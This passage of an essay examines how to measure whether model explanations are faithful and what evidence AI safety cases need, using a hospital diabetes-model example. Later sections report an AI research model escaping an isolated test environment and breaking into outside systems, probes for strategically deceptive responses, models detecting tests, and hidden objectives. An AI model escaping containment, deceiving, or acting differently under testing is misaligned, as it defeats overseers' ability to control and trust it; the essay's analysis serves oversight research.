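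Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these scores can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. We can restate their example for the hospital. Suppose the forest gives a patient a risk of 1.00. Replacing one of the patient's measurements with a healthy reference value lowers the risk by 0.60 for weight, 0.15 for age, 0.10 for blood sugar and 0.05 for earlier admissions. If the analysts keep only two of the patient's measurements, the risk is

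- 0.05 with weight and age,
- 0.25 with weight and admissions,
- 0.30 with blood sugar and admissions,
- 0.35 with age and blood sugar.

The table scores three attributions. R is the two features with the highest values, and infidelity uses changes to one feature at a time.

| Attributions (weight, age, blood sugar, admissions) | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
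|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | Weight, age | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | Age, blood sugar | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | Blood sugar, admissions | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Age and blood sugar score best on sufficiency, because those two alone preserve the most risk. Blood sugar and admissions score best on comprehensiveness, because removing them leaves a risk of only 0.05. The attribution with perfect infidelity scores worst on both. It correctly gives the effect of changing each feature alone, but the features interact, so those effects do not show what happens when two change together. These differences are not due to noise, because every number in the table is exact.

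According to Shanklin and colleagues, anyone who defines such a score makes three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight published scores in terms of these choices, and the table shows four of them.

| Score | Altered inputs | Response that counts in favour | Combination |
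|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | A chosen range of changes | Output changes by the predicted amount | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Output falls more where attributions are larger | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | Output falls | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | Output stays high | One comparison |

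Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three reasons why scores might disagree. Researchers might have rival concepts of faithfulness, make the same general concept precise in different ways, or measure the same precise quantity with different errors. They think the eight scores differ mainly in how they make the concept precise. All eight measure an explanation against the model's behaviour, but an explanation that names weight and age is ambiguous. It could mean that the output depends on weight and age, or that they are enough to produce it. Both claims are about the model, and one can be true while the other is false.

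### The notice after a refused loan

If an explanation leaves unclear which claim it makes, we may be able to tell from how it is used. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the lender to state the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rules requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered. The notice is meant to discourage discrimination and to show applicants where they fell short, so they can improve their finances or correct errors in their records.

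Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons given in a notice to a rejected applicant. They group related features into factors and replace the applicant's values with those of an approved reference applicant. They then use Shapley values to divide the resulting difference in predicted risk among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores highest on a version of faithfulness correlation, so the procedure already contains a definition of faithfulness.

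The law and its purposes help to settle which reference applicant to use. The bank's researchers illustrated their method with a strongly favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each measurement. Shanklin and colleagues argue for someone close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. One example method in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The bank's procedure allows a reference applicant near the threshold.

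Interactions between factors are harder to attribute. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice listing the two largest factors names late payments and inquiries. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If that figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

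Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also disagree about this notice, if we calculate both in log-odds. Compare it with one that names credit use and late payments:

| Factors named | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Credit use and late payments | 6.5 | 7.0 |

Sufficiency supports the bank's choice, while comprehensiveness supports the notice that would help the applicant more. But comprehensiveness, or the effect of correcting one factor, is not always the right rule. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one alone changes nothing, so a lender that ranked factors by their separate effects would mention neither. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open how to treat interactions. They ask anyone who prefers the Shapley ranking to explain why shares of responsibility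 should decide what the applicant learns.

### Different questions or unreliable answers?

Some researchers draw a bleaker conclusion from the disagreements. Shanklin and colleagues quote an earlier study that found certain scores "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Shanklin and colleagues' own account explains part of the evidence better. *DocXEval* (2026), which compared scores for models that read documents, found no correlation between infidelity and the other faithfulness scores. Infidelity tests the sizes of attributions, while many other scores use only their order, so a low correlation may not indicate an error. Tomsett and colleagues' two deletion orders also test different claims.

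But differences in the claims being tested cannot explain every failure. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) used three classifiers to detect whether a model acknowledged a hint in the same written reasoning, and the measured faithfulness depended on the classifier. A score can also be a poor test of a well-chosen claim, for instance when it relies on inputs unfamiliar to the model, as deletion tests do. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that early answering has this problem because it leaves the model with broken sentences.

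The near-chance results on language models are stronger evidence of unreliability, because the researchers had an independent reason to consider one explanation more faithful. But the scores may still be testing different claims. Replacing reasoning with dots tests whether the answer depends on the written text, and an explanation can state the model's reason correctly even if the model would give the same answer without that text. Shanklin and colleagues' analysis does not resolve this, because it covers only feature attributions and selected features, and only scores that alter inputs to a fixed model.

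The two readings call for different remedies, and a user of these scores needs both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting several scores along with their disagreements, which is sensible when nobody knows how the explanation will be used. When the use is known, averaging sufficiency and comprehensiveness would only mix two distinct claims. If the hospital wants to know whether the forest would still call a patient high-risk without the age field, it should use a score that removes age, because low sufficiency would not answer that question. It should then test the score on copies of the forest that it has built to rely on age to a known degree. The hospital has to choose and test the score before scoring its own explanation, because with more than 400 scores available, it could probably find one that makes almost any explanation look faithful.

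## What an explanation must show when a safety case relies on it

After choosing and testing a faithfulness score, the hospital must decide how good an explanation has to be to help justify approving the forest. That depends on how reviewers use the explanation in the safety case. If they only use it to find possible faults, they can check each one by running the forest. If they approve the forest because the explanation shows no faults, they need much stronger evidence that the explanation describes the forest correctly.

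### The parts of a safety case

Engineers have used safety cases for decades, starting with the British nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, adapt them to the most capable general-purpose AI systems and divide them into four parts:

- **Scope** describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds, including who can use the system and which safeguards are in place.
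- **Objectives** define "safe enough", for example as an upper limit on the yearly probability of a disaster.
- **Arguments** are a hierarchy of claims that together imply that the system meets the objectives. The developer also explains how confident it is in each claim.
- **Evidence** consists of the test results and reports that support the claims, with details of how people produced them.

The hospital's scope might be the current version of the forest, used for adult patients by clinicians who make the final decision. Its objective might be to miss no more than a certain share of the patients who will develop diabetes. One claim in the argument would be that the forest relies on medically sensible measurements, and the evidence would be the small surrogate tree and its agreement score.

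A safety case starts by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Buhl and colleagues stress that the argument must be about outcomes, so a list of the tests the developer has run is not enough. The hospital therefore has to explain why 95% agreement between the tree and the forest makes harm to patients unlikely.

Some safety cases need no explanation of how a model works. Buhl and colleagues sketch one which argues that a general-purpose model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tries. The evidence includes capability tests, expert consultation and a report by outside testers who try to provoke dangerous behaviour. For much more capable systems, they expect developers to argue instead that safeguards work or that the system will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophic harm. This last claim is harder to test from outputs alone, so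 developers are more likely to need explanations to support it.

### What published guidance asks of the evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a reusable template for safety cases. It sorts evidence into seven families: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal methods, operational or field data, and model-based. Explanations of a network's internal workings fit most naturally in the mechanistic family and could support what the template calls a causal or explanatory argument.

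The template's quality criteria for evidence are meant to make a safety case robust, traceable and sufficient, but traceable evidence can still use the wrong validation criterion. The hospital could document exactly how it measured the tree's accuracy against patient outcomes, and that record would still not show what the forest relies on. Reviewers would reject this evidence as insufficient only if they recognised that a claim about the forest requires comparing the tree with the forest.

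Lee and colleagues also point out that developers often have to evaluate AI systems without a stable set of right answers. Agreement has a practical advantage in this situation, because anyone who can run the model can measure agreement on any number of unlabelled cases. Finding the model's errors still requires true labels, however.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI safety cases from the perspective of safety engineering. In one of their examples, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect the two. The hospital would make the same mistake if it cited "95% agreement" as evidence that the forest relies on sensible measurements without explaining why agreement supports that claim. Kane's chain of inferences from a score to a decision is one way to supply the missing argument.

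They also object to safety cases that concentrate on tests shortly before release. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because test planes don't crash. A safety case in their sense covers a system's whole life, from early design to retirement. It is organised around hazards, or potential sources of harm, and records what the developers did about each one and what risk remains.

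The main text of *Clear, Compelling Arguments* sets no test for whether an explanation matches the model. It mentions research on internal mechanisms as one way to inform a safety case, and says safety specialists in other fields should find this kind of qualitative reasoning familiar. Its emphasis on hazards implies that if the greatest hazard is a patient whom the forest wrongly classes as low-risk, the hospital needs to measure agreement on such patients separately.

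### Claims that tests of behaviour cannot support

Some claims in a safety case are about what a model will not do. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reviews 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments. It argues that regulators increasingly want evidence that models have no hidden objectives, while most of the available evidence comes from observing outputs. Outputs observed during testing cannot distinguish a model that is concealing an objective from one that has none.

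Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often enough for narrower claims, such as a limit on bias or the presence of a capability. They call a safety claim "fragile assurance" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it, or if the evidence offered does not justify it. A fragile claim may still be true. By this definition, a surrogate's accuracy gives only fragile support to a claim about what the forest relies on.

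The European Union's AI Act leaves the same gap. It requires that people overseeing certain systems can "correctly interpret" the output, but Seth and Sankarapu note that it sets no threshold for fidelity, or agreement, and no method for verifying an interpretation. A heat map could satisfy a permissive reading of this requirement without accurately describing the model.

They propose a pilot scheme with more specific requirements. A developer would claim that its model reliably behaves in a certain way in a stated context, such as refusing to give detailed help with making biological weapons. Besides ordinary refusal rates, the developer would supply three kinds of evidence, each with a minimum standard set in advance by an independent body.

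| Evidence | Minimum standard | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe predicts from the model's activations whether a prompt calls for the behaviour | AUROC of at least 0.95 on new examples | The probe's prediction with the type of prompt |
| Removing certain components makes the model refuse less often | A fall of at least 1.5 standard deviations in the refusal rate | The model's outputs with and without the components |
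| The probe's signal or the components' role emerged during safety training | Any positive difference | The trained model with an earlier version |

An outside verifier would reproduce the results on secure hardware, with the model's weights sealed inside, and publish the outcome whether or not the reproduction succeeded.

Only removing components directly tests what the model's outputs depend on. A probe could meet its standard even if the model recognised every weapons request and then ignored that information. The comparison with an earlier version is a kind of discriminant test that uses the model before safety training as the control, but it is very easy to pass because any positive difference is enough. Seth and Sankarapu rely on agreement between these results and treat no single one as decisive. They also acknowledge that a developer could train a model to pass the tests even if the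 measured structure is not what makes the model safe.

The pilot would not verify the absence of hidden objectives either. It covers only claims that a verifier can decide with held-out examples, and no set of examples can decide whether a model has a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu say that research on internal mechanisms is too immature to close the gap alone. They think secure hardware can already run the probes, and some of the smaller removal experiments, on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Full experiments on models with more than 405 billion parameters are not yet feasible.

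In one study, linear probes caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive responses while raising false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses, of which ten are deceptive. The probe would catch nine or ten of them, but it would also flag about 100 honest responses. This is useful for deciding which responses to investigate, but it doesn't show that a model is never deceptive, especially if its deception takes a form that the probe's developers did not test.

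### Evidence requirements at OpenAI

OpenAI strengthened its procedures after July 2026, when one of its research models escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

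The journalist 卜 describes several of the proposed checks in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Another team member looks for weaknesses in the safety argument and writes a dissenting report, and any of the senior leaders who review the argument can veto the training run. After a serious incident, researchers must investigate the cause with experiments that remove part of the process or resample the model's behaviour. An explanation of the incident would therefore have to hold up under intervention, which is a stronger requirement than fitting the record of what happened.

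OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers three stages: research, employee use and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI said its stronger evidence requirements slow releases, and that it had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

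Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI also tests how easily people or other systems can monitor it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives the example of a model that is easier to monitor because it writes its intention to cheat in its reasoning. Other tests replay records of employees' coding sessions to see how the model tends to behave.

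Monitorability is the closest of these requirements to a check of agreement, because it concerns what the model's reasoning reveals about its conduct. It is narrower than faithfulness. If a model's reasoning always revealed any plan to cheat, the model would be easy to monitor for cheating, even if the reasoning was wrong about how the model solved ordinary problems. That may be enough for monitoring, but a safety case that relies on claims about how the model solves those problems would need more evidence.

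### Two surrogates for one model

None of these requirements sets a level of agreement between an explanation and the model it describes. A single threshold would not be enough anyway, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the hospital replaces the forest with a better model that is right on 9,500 of 10,000 test patients. The hospital's analysts have fitted two surrogates, A and B, and must choose one for the safety case.

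| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 9,550 (95.5%) | 9,500 (95.0%) |
| Agreement with the model | 9,150 (91.5%) | 9,800 (98.0%) |
| Agreement where the model is right | 9,100 of 9,500 (95.8%) | 9,400 of 9,500 (98.9%) |
| Model's errors that the surrogate reproduces | 50 of 500 (10%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Errors on patients the model gets right | 400 | 100 |
| Error consistency with the model | 0.06 | 0.79 |

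A is half a percentage point more accurate than B, but it reproduces only a tenth of the model's errors. A reviewer who studied A would also see mistakes the model does not make, because 400 of A's 450 errors are on patients the model gets right. B describes the model better because it reproduces most of the model's errors and adds only 100 others.

Overall agreement ranks these two surrogates correctly, but a perfect predictor of diabetes would agree with the model on 95% of cases, more than A does, without reproducing any of the model's errors. The hospital should therefore report agreement on those errors separately.

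Even that figure is not detailed enough if some errors are much more dangerous than others. Suppose 120 of the model's 500 errors are patients whom it classes as low-risk but who will develop diabetes, and the other 380 are false alarms. If the 100 errors that B fails to reproduce are all among those 120, B reproduces only 20 of the most dangerous errors, despite its 98% overall agreement.

B may also give the wrong reasons for the errors it does reproduce, for example by splitting on age when the model relies on earlier admissions. None of the figures in the table would show this.

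### Matching the evidence to the claim

The hospital's claim that the model "relies on medically sensible measurements" combines a claim about the model, for instance that it relies on blood sugar, with a claim about the world, that blood sugar is a sound basis for predicting diabetes. Agreement and interventions on the model can support the first claim, but the second needs evidence from patients. A safety case should separate the two, because otherwise strong evidence for one can hide weak evidence for the other.

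The guidance supports some of the requirements in the next table. Feakins and colleagues want evidence to follow hazards, and Buhl and colleagues require a new safety case when a system has improved beyond the margin its developer allowed for. The rest of the table is a synthesis of the evidence on surrogates, attributions and internal mechanisms, and no regulator or standard prescribes it as a whole.

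| Type of claim | Agreement on errors and hazardous cases | Discriminant test | Intervention | Reliability | Recheck after an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model will give certain outputs | Essential | Useful, but not essential | Needed for conditions that the data do not cover | Agreement should hold across new samples | Essential |
| The model relies on certain information | Necessary, but not enough | Important | Essential | Different methods and samples should give the same basis | Essential |
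| The model lacks a certain behaviour | Useful for finding known failures, but cannot prove absence | Compare with models that have the behaviour | Essential, with attempts to trigger the behaviour | Rates of missed flaws and false alarms must be known | Essential |
| Something is true of the world | Not relevant | Not relevant | On the world, if the claim is causal | The finding should hold in new data | Needed when the world or the data change |

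#### Claims about outputs

If B reliably predicts which patients the model will class as low-risk, the hospital can use it for that purpose even if B and the model depend on different measurements. The hospital should still check that B works under the conditions in which clinicians will use the model, including rare and dangerous ones.

A discriminant test matters less here. B might predict the failures of any good diabetes model equally well, because some patients are hard for every model. B would then be a poor guide to what distinguishes this model, but its predictions of this model's outputs would be just as useful.

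The number of hazardous cases matters more. If the test data contain only 20 patients with a rare and dangerous condition and B matches the model on all 20, its true agreement rate for such patients could still be as low as 86%, at the 95% confidence level. The hospital would need more such patients, or realistic artificial records, before it could claim near-perfect agreement.

#### Claims about what the model relies on

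If the safety case makes a claim about the model's basis, the hospital also has to rule out that B only describes which patients are hard. Suppose a control model is also 95% accurate, and B agrees with it on 97% of patients. B must then reproduce 350 of the control's 500 errors, only 50 fewer than the 400 it reproduces for the model it is meant to explain. The discriminant score is only one percentage point, so most of B's success comes from something the two models share.

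This does not prove that B is wrong. The two models may rely on the same measurements, in which case a correct explanation of one would also describe the other. To find out, the analysts need to intervene, for example by changing the age in 1,000 records while keeping everything else fixed. If B's prediction changed for 300 patients but the model's output changed for only 40, B would have wrongly predicted a change for at least 260 patients. The hospital could then no longer use B to claim that the model relies on age in the way B suggests.

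An explanation must also be reliable. If the analysts refit B to a new sample and its main split changes from age to earlier admissions, they have no good reason to present either version as the basis for the model's outputs until they have run the model on records where the two versions give different results.

An organization can run only the tests that its access to the model allows. A hospital that rents a model from another company can usually edit records and observe the outputs, but it can't remove internal components. The hospital should limit its claims to what the tests it can run support, or arrange for an independent party with more access to run the others.

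#### Claims that a behaviour is absent

An explanation that shows no sign of a flaw supports the claim that there is none only if it would probably have revealed one. Tests with planted flaws can estimate that probability for particular kinds and sizes of flaw. The hospital might then claim that a method which found 96% of planted flaws above a certain size found none in this model, which is much more defensible than claiming that the model has no flaws.

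Ordinary testing has a similar limit. If 3,000 randomly chosen cases produce no failures, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. But a rate just below 0.1% would still mean almost 10,000 failures over 10 million uses. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. An ordinary forest will, but some language models can detect tests, and OpenAI's guidelines include tracking whether they change their behaviour as a result.

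When the evidence is too weak to support a claim of absence, it may be best to change the claim. Seth and Sankarapu recommend this if researchers cannot make evidence from internal mechanisms reproducible enough. A developer could instead claim a specific probability that monitors will detect an attempt to disable a safeguard, and could limit what the model can do before anyone responds. This claim is easier to test than the claim that the model would never make such an attempt.

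#### Claims about the world

To show that blood sugar predicts diabetes, the hospital must test the relationship in patients whose data the analysts did not use. If the claim is causal, for example that lowering blood sugar reduces the risk of diabetes, it needs a clinical trial or another sound way of estimating causal effects. Changing blood sugar in a record and rerunning the model shows only how the model responds.

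#### Rechecking after an update

An explanation can become wrong when the model changes. Lee and colleagues note that many applications depend on a language model owned by another company, which may change it without notice. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case includes a margin for expected improvements. OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause all affected training runs when a new finding might invalidate the safety argument.

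The surrogate's accuracy cannot reveal such a change. Suppose an update corrects 200 of the model's 500 errors, all of them errors that B reproduced, and introduces 100 new errors on patients B gets right. The updated model is wrong on 400 patients. If the analysts keep the old version of B, the scores are:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 95.0% | 96.0% |
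| B's accuracy | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| B's agreement with the model | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Model's errors that B reproduces | 400 of 500 (80%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

B's accuracy stays the same because neither B nor the patients' outcomes have changed. Its overall agreement falls by only three points, even though it now describes just half of the model's errors. A hospital that monitored accuracy alone would see a better model and an unchanged surrogate, and might conclude that its safety case was still sound.

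### Replacing the model instead of explaining it

Rudin would question why the hospital needs a separate explanation. She distrusts any explanation that matches its model imperfectly, and argues that a perfect match would make the model unnecessary. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends a model that people can understand directly. Her example for predicting rearrest is a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences, which is about as accurate as COMPAS.

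This is a strong argument when a simple model performs well enough. If the hospital replaced its model with A, errors would fall from 500 to 450, and A's low agreement with the old model would no longer matter. Clinicians could also read A's rules directly and see exactly which measurements the system relied on.

But high accuracy would not make A safe. The old model also got only 50 of A's 450 errors wrong, so A would misjudge 400 patients whom the old model judged correctly. If 300 of A's errors were missed cases of diabetes, compared with 120 for the old model, A would be more accurate overall but more dangerous. The hospital would need a new safety case based on A's own errors, and could not rely on A's higher overall accuracy or the evidence collected for the old model.

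Replacement is also not always possible, because no short list of rules can write software or hold a conversation as well as a large language model. Developers who use such a model still have to support any claim they make about how it works. Rudin's argument is still useful for the hospital's safety case, which can address whether a readable model would do the job as well and, if so, why the hospital uses one that it has to explain.

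### Can the tests be too strict?

A safety case that accepted only explanations that passed every test in the table would exclude a lot of useful evidence, such as the imperfect but informative explanations that Mayne and colleagues studied. Seth and Sankarapu worry that readers could mistake their argument for a general dismissal of behavioural tests, which they consider the best available evidence for many claims. A developer faced with an impossible standard might also stop producing explanations, and reviewers would know less about the model.

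Much of this problem disappears if reviewers distinguish between using an explanation to find a fault and using it to rule one out. Suppose a reviewer notices that B classes slim patients with a family history of diabetes as low-risk. She runs the model on several such records and finds that the model does too. The model's outputs establish the fault, so it hardly matters whether B's overall agreement was 98% or 60%. If B had been wrong about these patients, she would have lost only the time it took to run the check.

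Approving the model because B shows no alarming rules relies on B including all the important ones. If B omits one, that rule could harm patients before anyone notices. The developer bears the burden of proof in a safety case, so reviewers can reasonably demand more from evidence that reassures them than from evidence that gives them something to investigate.

Safety engineers also adjust their standards to the risk. Feakins and colleagues describe Safety Integrity Levels, which start with a risk assessment and set a target for how much a safeguard must reduce the risk. They also describe the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an organisation stop reducing a risk when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The hospital has little excuse for skipping the test of editing 1,000 records and rerunning its model, because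 it takes little effort. For a very large language model, a full set of experiments on internal components may be impracticable, in which case the developer should make a narrower claim.

Partial evidence can also be enough when an explanation is only one of several safeguards. OpenAI combines training its models to behave as intended with isolation, systems that block dangerous actions, and monitoring, so that one layer can limit the harm if another fails. The benefit depends on whether the layers fail in different cases. Suppose checks based on B catch 80% of the model's dangerous errors, while clinicians working separately catch 50%. If their misses are independent, 10% of the errors get past both. If the clinicians miss every error the checks miss, 20% get past both, the same as without their review.

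The hospital can estimate this overlap by giving clinicians cases that B fails to describe and counting how many of the model's errors they catch. If they catch few, the hospital should record the remaining risk to those patients, and the person responsible for the model has to decide whether to accept that risk or restrict the model's use.
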